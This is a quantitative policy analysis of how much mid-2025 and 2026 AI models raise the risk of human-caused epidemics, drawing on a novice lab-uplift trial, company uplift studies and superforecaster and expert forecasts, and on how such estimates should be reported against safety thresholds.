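Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, tested whether AI helps novices with physical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study, which recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Earlier published studies of this kind had ten participants or fewer.

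The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the latest models, without the usual safety filters, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone had an equipped laboratory and all the materials, but no instructions or human help. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

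The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent), and the difference was not significant.

Both rates were far lower than the researchers had planned for, and lower than forecasters had predicted. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. If AI had no effect, a non-significant result would have been about 95 per cent likely. That makes a non-significant result about 3.5 times as likely if AI has no effect as if it triples the odds, but only about 1.5 times as likely as if it doubles them, so the trial is fair evidence against a large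 effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

The other results lean towards a modest benefit. The trial had five tasks, including two outside the core sequence, and success rates were higher with AI on four of them. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions (80 against 63 per cent), but this was one of many comparisons and could be due to chance. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and more people reached each one with AI than without, except for the final step in assembling DNA.

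After seeing these results, the researchers combined all the tasks in one statistical model. It estimated success on a typical task at 1.4 times the internet-only rate, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For completing all three core tasks, the same model's estimate was only 1.3 times the internet-only rate, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. That is well below the 2.7 an analyst would get by multiplying 1.4 by itself for each of the three tasks. One likely reason is that the same capable people tend to succeed at every stage. Another is that a task most people already manage leaves little room for improvement.

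The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants didn't have to find materials or set up a laboratory, and they practised the tasks separately instead of completing a whole project. It was harder in that they could not study at home and had only 156 hours, about a month of full-time work, which is the minimum for a serious attempt in Righetti's model.

Righetti, who also helped to run the trial, writes for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. But he warns that trials may understate how much AI can help a real attacker, because participants can be slow to learn how to use it. For example, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. However, people who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, did no better at cell culture, which weakens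 that explanation.

### Why novices gained so little at the bench

The same generation of models that outscored virologists on written tests made little measurable difference in the laboratory. This is partly because experts write the test questions, describing each problem in precise, technical language and including the relevant details. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know which details matter or recognise a wrong answer.

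Text is also a poor way to teach some physical skills. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI came to find it less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

The models' own mistakes explain some of the participants' failures, so this is weaker support than it first appears for Ouagrham-Gormley's argument that tacit knowledge is the main barrier. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. The original analysis had found that 56 people in the AI group asked for the correct materials for assembling DNA, but only 12 of them went on to succeed. The other 44 seemed to have failed because they lacked manual skill.

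But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people made a final attempt that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 per cent) succeeded. Choosing the pieces is a problem a computer can solve, but the models often gave bad advice about it. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory.

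Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and respond better to badly written questions. A repeat of the trial could therefore show a larger effect, at least on this task. The effect on the whole sequence might not be larger, because novices also found it hard to produce the virus, and that step depended more on handling.

More than half of the trial participants who had only the internet learned to grow cells, which specialists had expected to be difficult without a teacher. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, with four SecureBio colleagues, 2026) argues that biosecurity professionals rely too much on inexperience as a defence. The trial supports this argument for basic skills, but about 19 in 20 participants still failed to complete the three tasks, even with everything they needed on the bench.

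### Company trials of newer models

AI companies test their models before release, mostly with written plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers in July and credited only Anthropic with a trial on human participants. Each group in that trial had just eight to ten people. OpenAI's GPT-4 trial was more than a year old by then, which may be why the comparison omits it.

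Later trials have been just as small:

| Model and date | Participants | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Biologists with doctoral training: 12 with the model, 10 with Claude Opus 4.6, 6 with the internet only | Written laboratory plan | 4.3 critical errors on average, against 6.6 with Opus 4.6; significantly better than the internet alone |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 10 biologists with doctoral training, all with the model | Plan for a catastrophic attack | No plan that graders thought both owed a lot to the model and was likely to succeed |
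| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Chemists with doctorates: 7 with the model, 3 with the internet only | Plan for a chemical attack | Moderate help |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | 6 biologists, each paired with an AI specialist | Plan to protect a crop from disease | Two of three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | 5 biologists, each paired with an AI specialist | Plan to protect a crop from disease | Specialists slightly ahead; graders could not reliably tell the groups apart |
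| Beam, November 2026 | A small group of novices | Written laboratory plan | No statistically significant result |

The April trial of laboratory plans has the clearest measurements. Anthropic had graders check each plan for 18 errors, any one of which would make the work fail. Even the best plan contained two. A plan with four of these errors will fail, as will a plan with seven, so having fewer errors helps only if someone later finds and corrects the rest. If each error had an even chance of being corrected, all the errors would be fixed once in 16 attempts for the plan with four and once in 128 for the plan with seven.

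Small groups also make the averages unreliable. Biologists using the older Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical errors, fewer than those using its successor, Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.5 group had four days to fit in 16 hours of work, instead of three, but chance may explain the difference just as well. The biologists using Mythos Preview seem to have added little, since the plans it produced alone averaged 4.0 critical errors, about the same as theirs.

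The crop exercises tested whether AI can replace rare expertise. Graders of the June exercise estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, and the teams did it in 16 hours. Every team had the model, so the exercise did not measure the time saved. The results support the narrower conclusion that, with AI, general biologists could write plans about as good as those of specialists. In September, Anthropic found that specialists kept a small advantage because they noticed technical problems that the model had missed.

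Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared novices using Beam with novices using Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and had no group with only the internet. This comparison is a sensible way to judge whether releasing one more model adds to the danger, but it can't show how far AI has changed the historical success rate, because both groups had AI. If every new model is slightly better than the last, a series of such comparisons could find little added risk each time while the total risk grew.

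Companies have had to make decisions on this evidence. Anthropic tightened its safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop weapons. It now treats its strongest models as if they can give such help, though it admits that it is hard to be sure. This is a reasonable rule for safeguards, where too much caution does relatively little harm. It can't serve as an estimate of the success rate, because failing to rule out an effect is different from measuring it. MCNAIR, which published an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 assessment, wants Anthropic to run larger human trials and commission independent assessments.

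### Novices, trained people and planners

Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing results from written tests, computer tasks and laboratory trials. The trials also involved different kinds of people. The best estimate for novices doing laboratory work is the Active Site figure of about 1.3, measured with mid-2025 models. The gain was several times larger for novices answering questions. The 2026 company trials mainly involved people with doctorates and tested them only on written work.

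It isn't clear what level of expertise lets people gain most from AI. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university biology may benefit more than complete beginners, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. In Anthropic's work with chemists, users with more expertise also got more out of Mythos 5. But people who already know a field have less to learn, and the crop exercises suggest that AI helps most when a capable scientist is working outside their speciality. In his piece for METR, Righetti calls for trials with teams of experts, which he expects to be much harder to run than trials with novices.

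The distinction between novices and trained people matters because the two groups contribute different shares of the baseline risk. Suppose that novices account for a fifth of it and trained people for the rest. Tripling the novices' chance of success would raise the total risk by 40 per cent, as would raising the trained people's chance by only half. A large trial of novices could therefore miss most of the change in risk, and a dramatic result for novices could add less to the total than it seemed to.

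Righetti's scenario with AI assumes an elevenfold gain in laboratory success for science graduates. Active Site measured nothing close to that, and the upper end of its trial's interval for the core tasks was 2.35. Mid-2025 models almost certainly did not help novices as much as the scenario assumes. Models have improved a great deal since then, and four new ones came out while the trial was running. Righetti proposes repeating such trials about every six months. The first trial cost $1.9 million, and he thinks a shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. Until a trial of similar size covers 2026 models, an analyst can reasonably use 1.3 as a low estimate of the multiplier for novices, but should also calculate the risk with a multiplier several times higher.

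## Comparing the result with superforecasters and domain experts

Righetti's model puts the annual chance of a lone actor starting an epidemic at 0.15 per cent without AI, and at about 1 per cent if AI can coach novices through both the laboratory work and the planning. No past events can confirm either figure, so analysts compare them with what other informed people expect. Such people have been forecasting attacks with weapons of mass destruction for more than 20 years, and the deadlines for several of their forecasts have passed.

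### Forecasts whose deadlines have passed

In *How to Stop Nuclear Terror*, the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison (2004) warned that unless the US government changed course quickly, a nuclear terrorist attack on the United States would be "more likely than not in the decade ahead". In a later article for Harvard's Belfer Center, he said the forecast ran to 2014 and assumed that governments everywhere did no more than they were already doing. No attack came. NDU Press (2018), the publisher of the US National Defense University, quotes him as again putting the chances at better than even, this time for the decade that began in 2015. That decade also ended without a nuclear terrorist attack.

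Richard Lugar, then chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, published the views of 85 mostly American specialists in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005). On average, they gave a nuclear attack a 16.4 per cent chance within five years and a 29.2 per cent chance within ten. The chance of a nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical attack within ten years came to 70 per cent, which one of Lugar's aides told Reuters was "a very conservative estimate". The median for a nuclear attack within five years was only 10 per cent, according to the Acronym Institute's *29% probability of nuclear attack in the next ten years* (2005), so a few very worried respondents seem to have pulled the averages up.

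A 2005 paper, reproduced in a review by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024), wrongly presents the survey's other ten-year averages as the chances of attacks on the United States. The respondents were considering attacks anywhere in the world, and their averages were 40 per cent for a radiological attack, 32.6 for a biological one and 30.5 for a chemical one. No nuclear attack and no major radiological or biological attack took place anywhere in the next ten years. But the Syrian government killed large numbers of people with sarin in 2013, so a chemical attack of the kind forecast did occur if the forecast is read as worldwide and attacks by states count. Leitenberg, who lists the survey among the most notorious predictions of mass-casualty terrorism, treats it as a forecast about terrorists only.

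In December 2008 a commission that Congress had set up to study weapons of mass destruction similarly warned that, unless governments acted decisively and urgently, terrorists would more likely than not use such a weapon somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. The commission thought a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one. Terrorists carried out some small chemical attacks in those five years, but none that fits the usual meaning of mass destruction. The commission's forecast, like Allison's, is hard to score because it was conditional. Governments did tighten their control of nuclear material after 2004, so Allison can reasonably say that the condition for his forecast wasn't met. That defence is weaker for his second forecast, which he made after much of the tightening.

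In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), the astronomer Martin Rees recounts a bet with more precise terms. He had bet that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in one incident, within a six-month period starting before 2021. The psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side in 2017, for $400. Pinker argued from base rates that extreme events of a kind that has never happened are unlikely. He added that few people want senseless destruction, let alone have the skill and discipline to engineer a disease. Rees replied that rare extremes account for most of the risk, so a long run of good years can be misleading.

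COVID-19 then passed the threshold easily, but nobody could establish whether it had come from an animal or a laboratory, so the two men put off deciding who had won. According to Ridley, a writer and friend of both, they agreed in 2022 that Rees would win if two of 11 listed public health agencies judged a laboratory leak more likely than not by the end of 2024. None had done so by December 2024. Pinker told Ridley that he put the probability of a leak at 60 per cent, but he still expected to win because the bet depended on what the agencies would say. Pinker (2024) conceded in *Betting men* that winning would not resolve the scientific question.

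The people who issued these warnings were not necessarily wrong. Respondents to Lugar's survey gave the most likely of the four attacks, a major radiological one, an average chance of 27.1 per cent over five years. They therefore thought it nearly three times as likely that there would be no such attack. Four years after the survey, the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) nevertheless remarked that 2010 would have to be a very grim year for the five-year estimates to be valid.

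The absence of a predicted event is more useful for comparing two forecasters. If "more likely than not" means 51 per cent, Allison gave a decade without a nuclear attack a 49 per cent chance. A rival who put the risk at 1 per cent would have given it a 99 per cent chance. One decade without an attack therefore favours the rival by about two to one, and two such decades by about four to one. Someone who initially favoured Allison by ten to one should still favour him by about 2.5 to one after two decades.

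The other failed forecasts count for less than the same number of independent errors would, because they covered overlapping years and came out of the same alarm after September 11 and the anthrax letters. Leitenberg describes this alarm as apprehension that "essentially fed on itself". The episode is a good reason to be wary when specialists agree on a high estimate of risk at a frightening time.

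### Estimates for epidemics that people cause

Lugar's respondents put the chance of a biological attack within ten years at about one in three, or roughly 4 per cent a year. Twenty years later, specialists gave much lower figures for a much deadlier event. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

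The median expert's answer was 0.3 per cent. It rose to 1.5 per cent if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Models had begun to outscore individual specialists on this set of practical questions. Some of the other 12 AI capabilities in the survey raised the forecast by about as much. The institute reports similar results for the superforecasters.

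If AI equalled the best virologists by early 2026, it would probably be advancing quickly in other ways too, and respondents may have been reacting to all of that, so the fivefold rise does not measure how much risk the virology ability alone would add. Anyone who answered both 0.3 and 1.5 per cent must have thought the advance had at most a one in five chance of happening, because a fifth of 1.5 per cent already accounts for the whole 0.3 per cent.

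The institute and SecureBio ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the top virologists in April 2025. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent expected AI to reach that level only after 2030.

Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied a risk of 1.5 per cent. But when the institute surveyed another group after o3's result, the median forecast for a very similar event was again 0.3 per cent. The new respondents may have given the test little weight, or the earlier ones may have assumed that any AI able to pass it would greatly help people with laboratory work. The second explanation fits the laboratory evidence better, because o3 and its contemporaries turned out not to be a great help to novices. The 1.5 per cent figure is therefore more useful as a forecast for AI that gives real practical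 help than as an estimate of the risk in 2025.

The institute also asked how safeguards would change the risk. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live virus. The estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also prevented users from getting round their models' safeguards, and the law required companies that make genetic material to screen customers and orders. The two measures would therefore remove about nine-tenths of the risk added by AI. However, the first measure included a requirement that developers keep their most advanced models proprietary. Some developers still publish powerful models for anyone to download, so the 0.4 per cent estimate assumes stricter controls than exist today. It is also a guess about how well the measures would work, from a group that included researchers at biosecurity think tanks, who may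 be inclined to believe such measures work.

All these figures include accidental releases as well as attacks. If accidents made up half of the 0.3 per cent and AI had no effect on them, the risk of a deliberate epidemic would have to rise ninefold, from 0.15 to 1.35 per cent, for the total to rise fivefold to 1.5 per cent.

Counting accidents also means the historical record may no longer be empty. In 2022 the institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Bridget Williams, who wrote about the tournament's biological questions with the institute, explains that if a panel of experts gave an outbreak of uncertain origin a 30 per cent chance of having come from a laboratory, it would count as 0.3 of an event.

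That rule gives a base rate of about 0.5 per cent a year when applied to COVID-19 and the 55 years to 2024. Pinker's 60 per cent chance of a laboratory origin would give 1.1 per cent. A forecast of 0.3 per cent matches the record only if that chance is about one in six. Superforecasters lean towards a natural origin, and a 2026 poll found that they did so about as strongly as two years before, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446*. Someone who finds a leak more plausible than superforecasters do should expect more human-caused epidemics, but has no additional reason to expect attacks.

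### A laboratory trial as a test of the forecasters

It will take years to score most of these forecasts, but the Active Site trial of novices in the laboratory provided an early check. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people what share of participants would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

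| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest to the trial's result, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. The virologists' main error was to overestimate novices working with only the internet, nearly a third of whom they expected to succeed. They thought AI would raise that rate by about a third. The superforecasters were nearly right about novices without AI, but expected AI to double their success rate. The trial's best estimate was that AI improved performance on the core tasks by a factor of about 1.3, with a wide margin of error, so the virologists' medians were closer on how much AI helps.

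The ranking is uncertain because the groups were small. None of the differences Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant, although the same order appeared in more than three-quarters of their random resamples of the data.

They also asked about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The second median of 0.3 per cent comes from this question, but the answers varied widely. A quarter of the respondents gave 0.005 per cent or less and another quarter gave 1 per cent or more, at least a 200-fold difference.

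Three months later, 65 of the 77 learned the results and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. This small change is consistent with their other answers, even though they had expected five times as many novices to succeed with AI as actually did. They put the outbreak risk at 0.3 per cent if a future trial found that 5 per cent of novices succeeded with AI, 0.7 per cent if 25 per cent did, and 1.3 per cent if half did. A fivefold increase in novices' success, from 5 to 25 per cent, therefore slightly more than doubled the forecast risk. This is sensible, because states, trained attackers and careless laboratories could also cause an outbreak, and none of them depends on what a novice can do.

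The forecasts were also much closer together in the second round. Parry and colleagues see this as a sign that information builds consensus. But the respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial's results, so some may have moved towards the group.

### Why the groups disagree

Superforecasters and experts were much further apart in the 2022 tournament. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives their forecasts for a genetically engineered pathogen that kills more than 1 per cent of the world's population. Superforecasters put the chance at 0.25 per cent by 2030 and 4 per cent by 2100, while experts put it at 1.22 per cent and 10.25 per cent. For human extinction caused by any pathogen by 2100, Williams reports a median forecast of 0.012 per cent among superforecasters and 1.01 per cent among specialists in biological risk, more than 80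 times as high.

Superforecasters may stay closer to base rates than domain experts do. Most teams in the tournament counted only successful uses of biological weapons, which gave them a base rate of zero for most kinds of attack. For natural pandemics that kill more than 1 per cent of humanity, they usually cited a historical rate of 0.3 to 0.35 per cent a year. If the superforecasters relied more on the historical record, the two groups should have differed most where there were no past cases to count. The forecasts up to 2030 fit this pattern, since the experts' implied annual risk was four and a half times the superforecasters' for engineered pathogens, but only twice as high for natural ones.

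But base rates can't fully explain this. Both groups put the risk of natural pandemics far below the historical rate, mainly because medicine has improved, so neither just copied the record. When the organisers asked about particular routes to disaster, such as laboratory escapes and the use of biological weapons, the two groups gave fairly similar answers, even though the record for most of these was just as empty.

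Williams suggests that some participants may not have connected their forecasts for particular routes to their overall forecast, or that the experts had other routes in mind, such as an AI that releases a pathogen itself. The gap on extinction might also have narrowed if participants had debated it. They debated most questions in teams, but the organisers excluded extinction for fear of spreading dangerous ideas. However, the teams did debate the engineered pathogen, and the experts' final figure for 2030 was still nearly five times as high.

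The explanation most favourable to the experts is that their technical knowledge may let them see dangers that generalists miss. If that were right, the people who knew the laboratory work best should have predicted the trial best, but the virologists did worst, perhaps because people who do a task every day forget how hard it was to learn. Knowledge does help with some questions, though. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scored the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions and found superforecasters and experts almost equally accurate overall. On four measures of AI progress, however, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent, compared with 9.7 per cent for the superforecasters.

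The choice of participants explains the pattern best. The tournament had only 14 specialists in biological risk, and seven of them completed the final survey that produced the extinction figure. The organisers had recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk, and they acknowledge that the specialists were probably more worried than most of their profession. For the 2025 study, the institute recruited more widely, including from leading molecular biology laboratories, and experts and superforecasters gave similar answers, as one would expect if recruitment had caused the earlier gap. But the two studies also asked about different events, and people may find it easier to agree about an epidemic with 100,000 deaths than about human extinction.

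Superforecasters are a selected group too, chosen for their accuracy on short-term questions, mostly about geopolitics, where predicting little change is often right. On the 38 scored questions, the typical superforecaster and the typical expert did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. This record can't show which group is right about a rare catastrophe. Ten more years without an epidemic would be only weak evidence for a forecast of 0.3 per cent a year over one of 1.5 per cent.

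The institute also found that people's accuracy on short-term questions in the tournament did not correlate with their views on long-term risks. In the later survey, the 15 people who had best predicted the laboratory trial gave a somewhat lower outbreak risk than the rest. Their estimate was 0.18 per cent before the results and 0.10 per cent afterwards. But ten of the 15 were superforecasters, so it is hard to tell whether their accuracy or being superforecasters explains the lower figure.

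### Predicting attacks and predicting AI

Superforecasters have a much worse record on AI itself. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annual revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd was more optimistic than most about FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, but he predicted a score of 32 per cent by the end of 2026, and models had reached 94 per cent by September. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

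Some groups have forecast AI progress more accurately. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7 per cent. But the same forecasters underestimated the score on a cybersecurity test by 20 points.

So superforecasters underestimated how well AI would do on tests of AI alone and overestimated how much it would help novices. These errors are compatible because the laboratory trial measured what people could do with existing models, while the other questions were about how fast models would improve. A forecaster who assumed that little would change would have done well on the trial and badly on the questions about improvement.

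Analysts can therefore use different people for different parts of the estimate. After seeing the trial's results, Parry and colleagues' respondents predicted that 7 per cent of novices would succeed with AI if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. Those figures depend on the speed of AI progress, so they are probably too low. Rodriguez and colleagues have already found that 2026 models avoid several of the mistakes that hindered the first participants.

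An analyst could replace those predictions with her own and keep the respondents' estimates of how dangerous each result would be. For example, she might think a trial of current models has a 60 per cent chance of finding a success rate of about 5 per cent, a 30 per cent chance of finding 25 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance of finding 50 per cent. The respondents' estimates of outbreak risk for those results are 0.3, 0.7 and 1.3 per cent a year, so the overall risk is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 1.3, or 0.52 per cent a year. This is about two and a half times the respondents' latest median.

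### What the GovAI reviewers' agreement is worth

Righetti asked six subject experts and five superforecasters to review his model in March and April 2025. They estimated each term themselves, saw what the model implied, and then gave an overall figure that could depart from it. Their overall figures look reassuringly close to his:

| Median or central estimate | Event | Annual risk without the AI advance | With it |
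|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Epidemic from a lone actor's attack, over 10,000 deaths | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| His 11 reviewers | Same | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| The six experts among them | Same | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2025 | Human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths, accidents included | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The institute's experts estimated the probability of a different event. Their question included accidents and every kind of attacker, which should raise the figure, but it required ten times as many deaths, which should lower it, so the similar numbers could be a coincidence.

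The reviewers considered the same event as Righetti, but the six experts thought AI would triple the risk, while he thought AI would increase it almost sevenfold. Their median estimate of expected deaths rose from 5,000 a year to 7,000, and his from 2,000 to 14,000. By these estimates, AI adds 2,000 deaths a year in the experts' view and 12,000 in his. For a company deciding whether a model needs stricter safeguards, that sixfold difference matters more than the similar baselines.

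Estimates of the individual terms also differed. The top of the superforecasters' range for how many science graduates would attempt an attack was about three times as high as Righetti's, while their range for the number of people without relevant training was only a little over half of his. Some reviewers' ranges for the same term did not overlap. Totals can therefore be similar even when people disagree about the terms, because differences in opposite directions can cancel out.

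The totals might also be similar because the reviewers read an earlier draft of Righetti's reasoning before giving their own figures. Afterwards they saw a summary of one another's answers and could revise their own. Righetti acknowledges that informed reviewers can engage with the details but may anchor on the author's numbers.

Some of the experts were also among Righetti's sources. He thanks Gary Ackerman and Rocco Casagrande, both reviewers, for earlier discussions or interviews. Ackerman founded the unconventional weapons division at START, whose CBRN database supplied several of the rates in the model. The institute recommended the five superforecasters for their high-quality answers in its 2025 study. Righetti wasn't picking people to agree with him, since he did not know the superforecasters' views when he accepted them and deliberately chose experts who had published different opinions.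 But the superforecasters and experts were still working largely from the same evidence.

Righetti's rate for plots against US presidents is about 40 times too high because of an arithmetic error. If the error was already in the draft, all 11 reviewers had the same wrong number when they judged how many people would attempt an attack, and it could have affected all of their judgments.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n people make equally large errors, and ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors, their average is worth

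independent opinions = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If ρ, the correlation between the reviewers' errors, is 0, 11 reviewers are equivalent to 11 independent opinions. If ρ is 0.5, they are equivalent to 1.8, and if it is 0.8, only 1.2. Nobody has measured the correlation here, but people who have read the same draft, used the same model and relied on the same few dozen cases are likely to make correlated errors.

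The institute's 2025 respondents are a better check in this respect, because they had not seen Righetti's estimates. He reports that their answers roughly match his result for a further scenario, in which AI also helps attackers identify dangerous viruses. But he used data from a forecasting survey to set some of his terms, so even this comparison may not be fully independent. A second team could provide a stronger test by estimating the same event from other records, such as police files on foiled plots, before seeing his figures.

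## Reporting the estimate and revising it

Readers of an estimate that AI raises the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic to 1 per cent also need to know how many deaths count as an epidemic, whether the figure includes accidents, which AI models it covers and how unsure the estimator is. Without those details, two officials could read the same number and plan for different events.

### What to report

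Righetti supplies most of what a reader needs by defining the event precisely and giving 90 per cent credible intervals with his central figures. His interval for the annual probability is 0.02 to 1.4 per cent without AI, and 0.15 to 13 per cent if AI can coach novices through the laboratory work and the planning.

A report should give a range for the increase in risk from AI, as well as for the risk before and after. The overlap between the before and after ranges doesn't show that AI might make no difference, because much of the uncertainty, such as how many people would attempt an attack, affects both in the same direction. Someone who thinks the baseline is near the top of its range should also expect a high figure with AI.

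A report should give the expected harm along with the probability, because equally likely events can kill very different numbers of people. Righetti estimates 14,000 deaths a year with AI, with an interval of 1,200 to 305,000, and 50,000 deaths if AI also helps attackers identify dangerous viruses. A report should also state whether such figures are means or medians, because the mean could be about four times the median in a range as lopsided as 1,200 to 305,000. Righetti's chart marks the 50th percentile, and if 14,000 is the median, the mean is closer to 60,000.

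Under the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*, intelligence analysts should distinguish judgements based on information from those that rest only on assumptions, and understand what follows if an assumption proves wrong. In Righetti's model, the assumption to flag is the radicalization rate, because his appendix supports a rate about 30 times lower than the one he uses for science graduates. He has put the model online, so readers can change any assumption and see the effect.

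An estimate's date matters because models change several times a year. Righetti ties his estimate to a condition instead of a particular model. It applies once a trial finds that AI enables an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to do the laboratory work, and once experts judge AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. The estimate doesn't go out of date with each release, but somebody still has to check whether current models meet the condition. Anthropic organises its risk reports around its own models. For each threat, it covers the relevant models, their capabilities, the safeguards and how those safeguards have changed since the last report. It would be best to combine the two approaches by stating a fixed condition and giving a dated judgement about which models meet it.

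### Numbers and words

Many governments express probability in words. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) describes the Probability Yardstick, which ties set phrases to ranges of probability, such as "likely" to roughly 55 to 75 per cent. According to the UK government, military intelligence analysts developed the original version in the early 2000s so that writers and readers would understand these phrases in the same way.

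The yardstick works well for questions such as whether an army will invade, but poorly for rare catastrophes. Its lowest phrase, "remote chance", covers everything up to about 5 per cent. Annual risks of 0.15, 0.3, 1 and 1.5 per cent all get this label, so it could stay the same even if AI multiplied the risk by seven. The label also depends on the period covered. A risk of 1 per cent a year is a "remote chance" over one year but "highly unlikely" over 15 years, because the cumulative risk is then 14 per cent.

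Describing a probability in words can also exaggerate the risk. Kempkey and colleagues use the yardstick to judge whether conflict and AI will increase the number of attempts, their success rate and their severity. They use "highly likely" for an increase of any size in the success rate, but a hurried reader could think they mean that a successful attack is highly likely. They point out that the yardstick was made for distinct events, not for changes in a quantity.

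For epidemics, a report should lead with numbers. It can borrow another British practice by rating confidence separately from probability. A 0.3 per cent estimate based on thousands of similar cases deserves more confidence than the same figure based on a few interviews.

### Comparing the estimate with a threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework explains when a model needs stronger safeguards. Righetti takes its threshold for "severe harm" to be $100 billion and compares this with the expected harm that AI adds each year. His scenario adds 12,000 deaths, which comes to about $100 billion if each death is valued at $8.3 million, so his central estimate is almost exactly at the threshold.

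| Estimate | Deaths AI adds per year | Cost at $8.3 million per death |
|---|---|---|
| Six expert reviewers | 2,000 | $17 billion |
| All 11 reviewers | 6,000 | $50 billion |
| Righetti | 12,000 | $100 billion |
| Righetti, if AI also helps identify dangerous viruses | 48,000 | $400 billion |

Small choices determine whether an estimate falls above or below the threshold. At the $6–7 million per life that Mueller and Stewart use, the 12,000 deaths cost only $72–84 billion. If the 14,000 total is a median, using the mean instead would put the added harm at around $400 billion.

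A company also has to decide how sure it must be that the harm exceeds the $100 billion line. The reviewers' central estimate is half that amount, but their interval for deaths with AI runs from 550 to 250,000 a year. If their uncertainty follows a log-normal curve, there is roughly a 40 per cent chance that the true harm is above the line. A company that acts only when the central estimate crosses the line would do nothing, while one that acts when there is a one in three chance of the harm exceeding it would tighten its safeguards. The second rule is more sensible when safeguards cost far less than the harm they could prevent.

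A report must also state what the threshold measures. Righetti applies it to expected harm per year. If it applied to the harm from a single event, an epidemic that killed a million people would be about 80 times the threshold, regardless of how likely the epidemic was or whether AI contributed to it.

### Why waiting for attacks teaches little

One way to check an estimate is to wait and see whether an attack happens. The experts' forecasts for human-caused epidemics were 0.3 per cent a year in general and 1.5 per cent if AI reached a certain level. The likelihood ratio from one year without an epidemic is

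e^(−0.003) ÷ e^(−0.015) = e^(0.012) ≈ 1.012

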